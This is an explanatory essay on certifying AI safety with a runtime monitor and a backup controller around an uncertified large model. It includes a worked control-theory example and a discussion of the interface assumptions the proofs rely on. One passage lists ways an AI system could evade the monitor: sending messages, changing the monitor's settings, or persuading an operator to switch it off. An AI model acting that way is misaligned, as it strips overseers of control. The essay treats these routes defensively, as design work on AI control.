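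The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, moves £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and verify software. Ammann also now considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The stated reasons for these changes are the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so they are not evidence that the mathematics failed. But the programme now aims mainly to verify what AI systems produce, and its plan does not include proving that a frontier model itself is safe.

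Ammann still includes learned controllers for power grids and similar systems among the possible applications. The plan for these relies on neural certificates, such as Lyapunov functions represented by neural networks, which are hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann also describes systems that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup.

### Certifying a small part around a large model

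A monitor and a backup controller can make a system safe without a proof about the large model. Suppose the model chooses actions $u$ for a machine whose state $x$ follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 0.1 ,$$

where $d$ is an outside disturbance and the machine is safe as long as $|x| \le 1$. The backup controller $u = -0.7x$ changes the equation to $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + d_t$. The S-procedure proves that it keeps the machine safe:

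$$1 - (0.5x+d)^2 - \tfrac12(1-x^2) - 2(0.01-d^2) = 0.48 + (0.5x-d)^2 > 0 .$$

The monitor accepts the large model's action only if $|1.2x+u| \le 0.9$, and otherwise applies the backup immediately. If it accepts the action, the next state is safe for every permitted disturbance, and the backup can take over from there. The proof does not use the large model's weights, so it holds for any number of parameters.

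This is a simple version of the black-box simplex architecture, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends. The main controller may take any action from which the backup can still recover, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead.

A simpler design lets the large model adjust the backup's action by at most 0.3 in either direction. The proof can then treat this adjustment as another disturbance. If the state starts between −0.8 and 0.8, it stays there, because $0.5\times0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8$. This design doesn't require judging individual actions, but it prevents the model from making larger corrections when they would be useful.

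### Assumptions at the interface

Both designs are only as reliable as the numbers in the proof. If the disturbance can actually reach 0.3, the monitor may accept an action that takes the state to 1.2. The state must also be measured correctly. If a large vision model estimates it from camera images, the proof needs a bound on that model's error. With an error of at most 0.05, the monitor would have to lower its limit from 0.9 to 0.84. Without a bound, no limit is safe, so the designer again has to certify a large network, this time the vision model.

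A learned world model creates the same difficulty. Its prediction error can be treated in the proof as part of the disturbance, like the truncation error in a reduced plant model, but only if someone has proved a bound on it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn such models with a measurable error, but a measured error is weaker evidence than a proved bound. If 10,000 random tests reveal no violation, we can be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03 percent under the test conditions. A controller that searches for high-scoring actions may steer the system to the states where the world model is wrong. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, also warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions too.

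Certifying one component inside a larger AI system also requires a bound on its inputs. Suppose a small classifier receives its input vectors from an uncertified language model, and its certificate covers only vectors of length at most 1. Shortening any longer vector to length 1 guarantees this bound without a proof about the language model. The vector may still misrepresent the text, however, so the classifier may reliably give the wrong answer.

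Finally, every action has to pass through the monitor. An AI system that can also send messages, change the monitor's settings or persuade an operator to switch the monitor off has effects that the equation for $x$ does not include. Formally verifying the surrounding software can block some of these routes. *Containment Verification* recommends adding sandboxing and strict limits on what the system can access, because its proof covers a mathematical model of the software and not timing, side channels or hardware faults.

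Blocking unsafe actions may also leave the task undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, in which stopping most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. In the control example, the backup only keeps the state near zero, so if the monitor keeps rejecting the large model's actions, the machine stays safe but does none of the work its operators installed the model to do.
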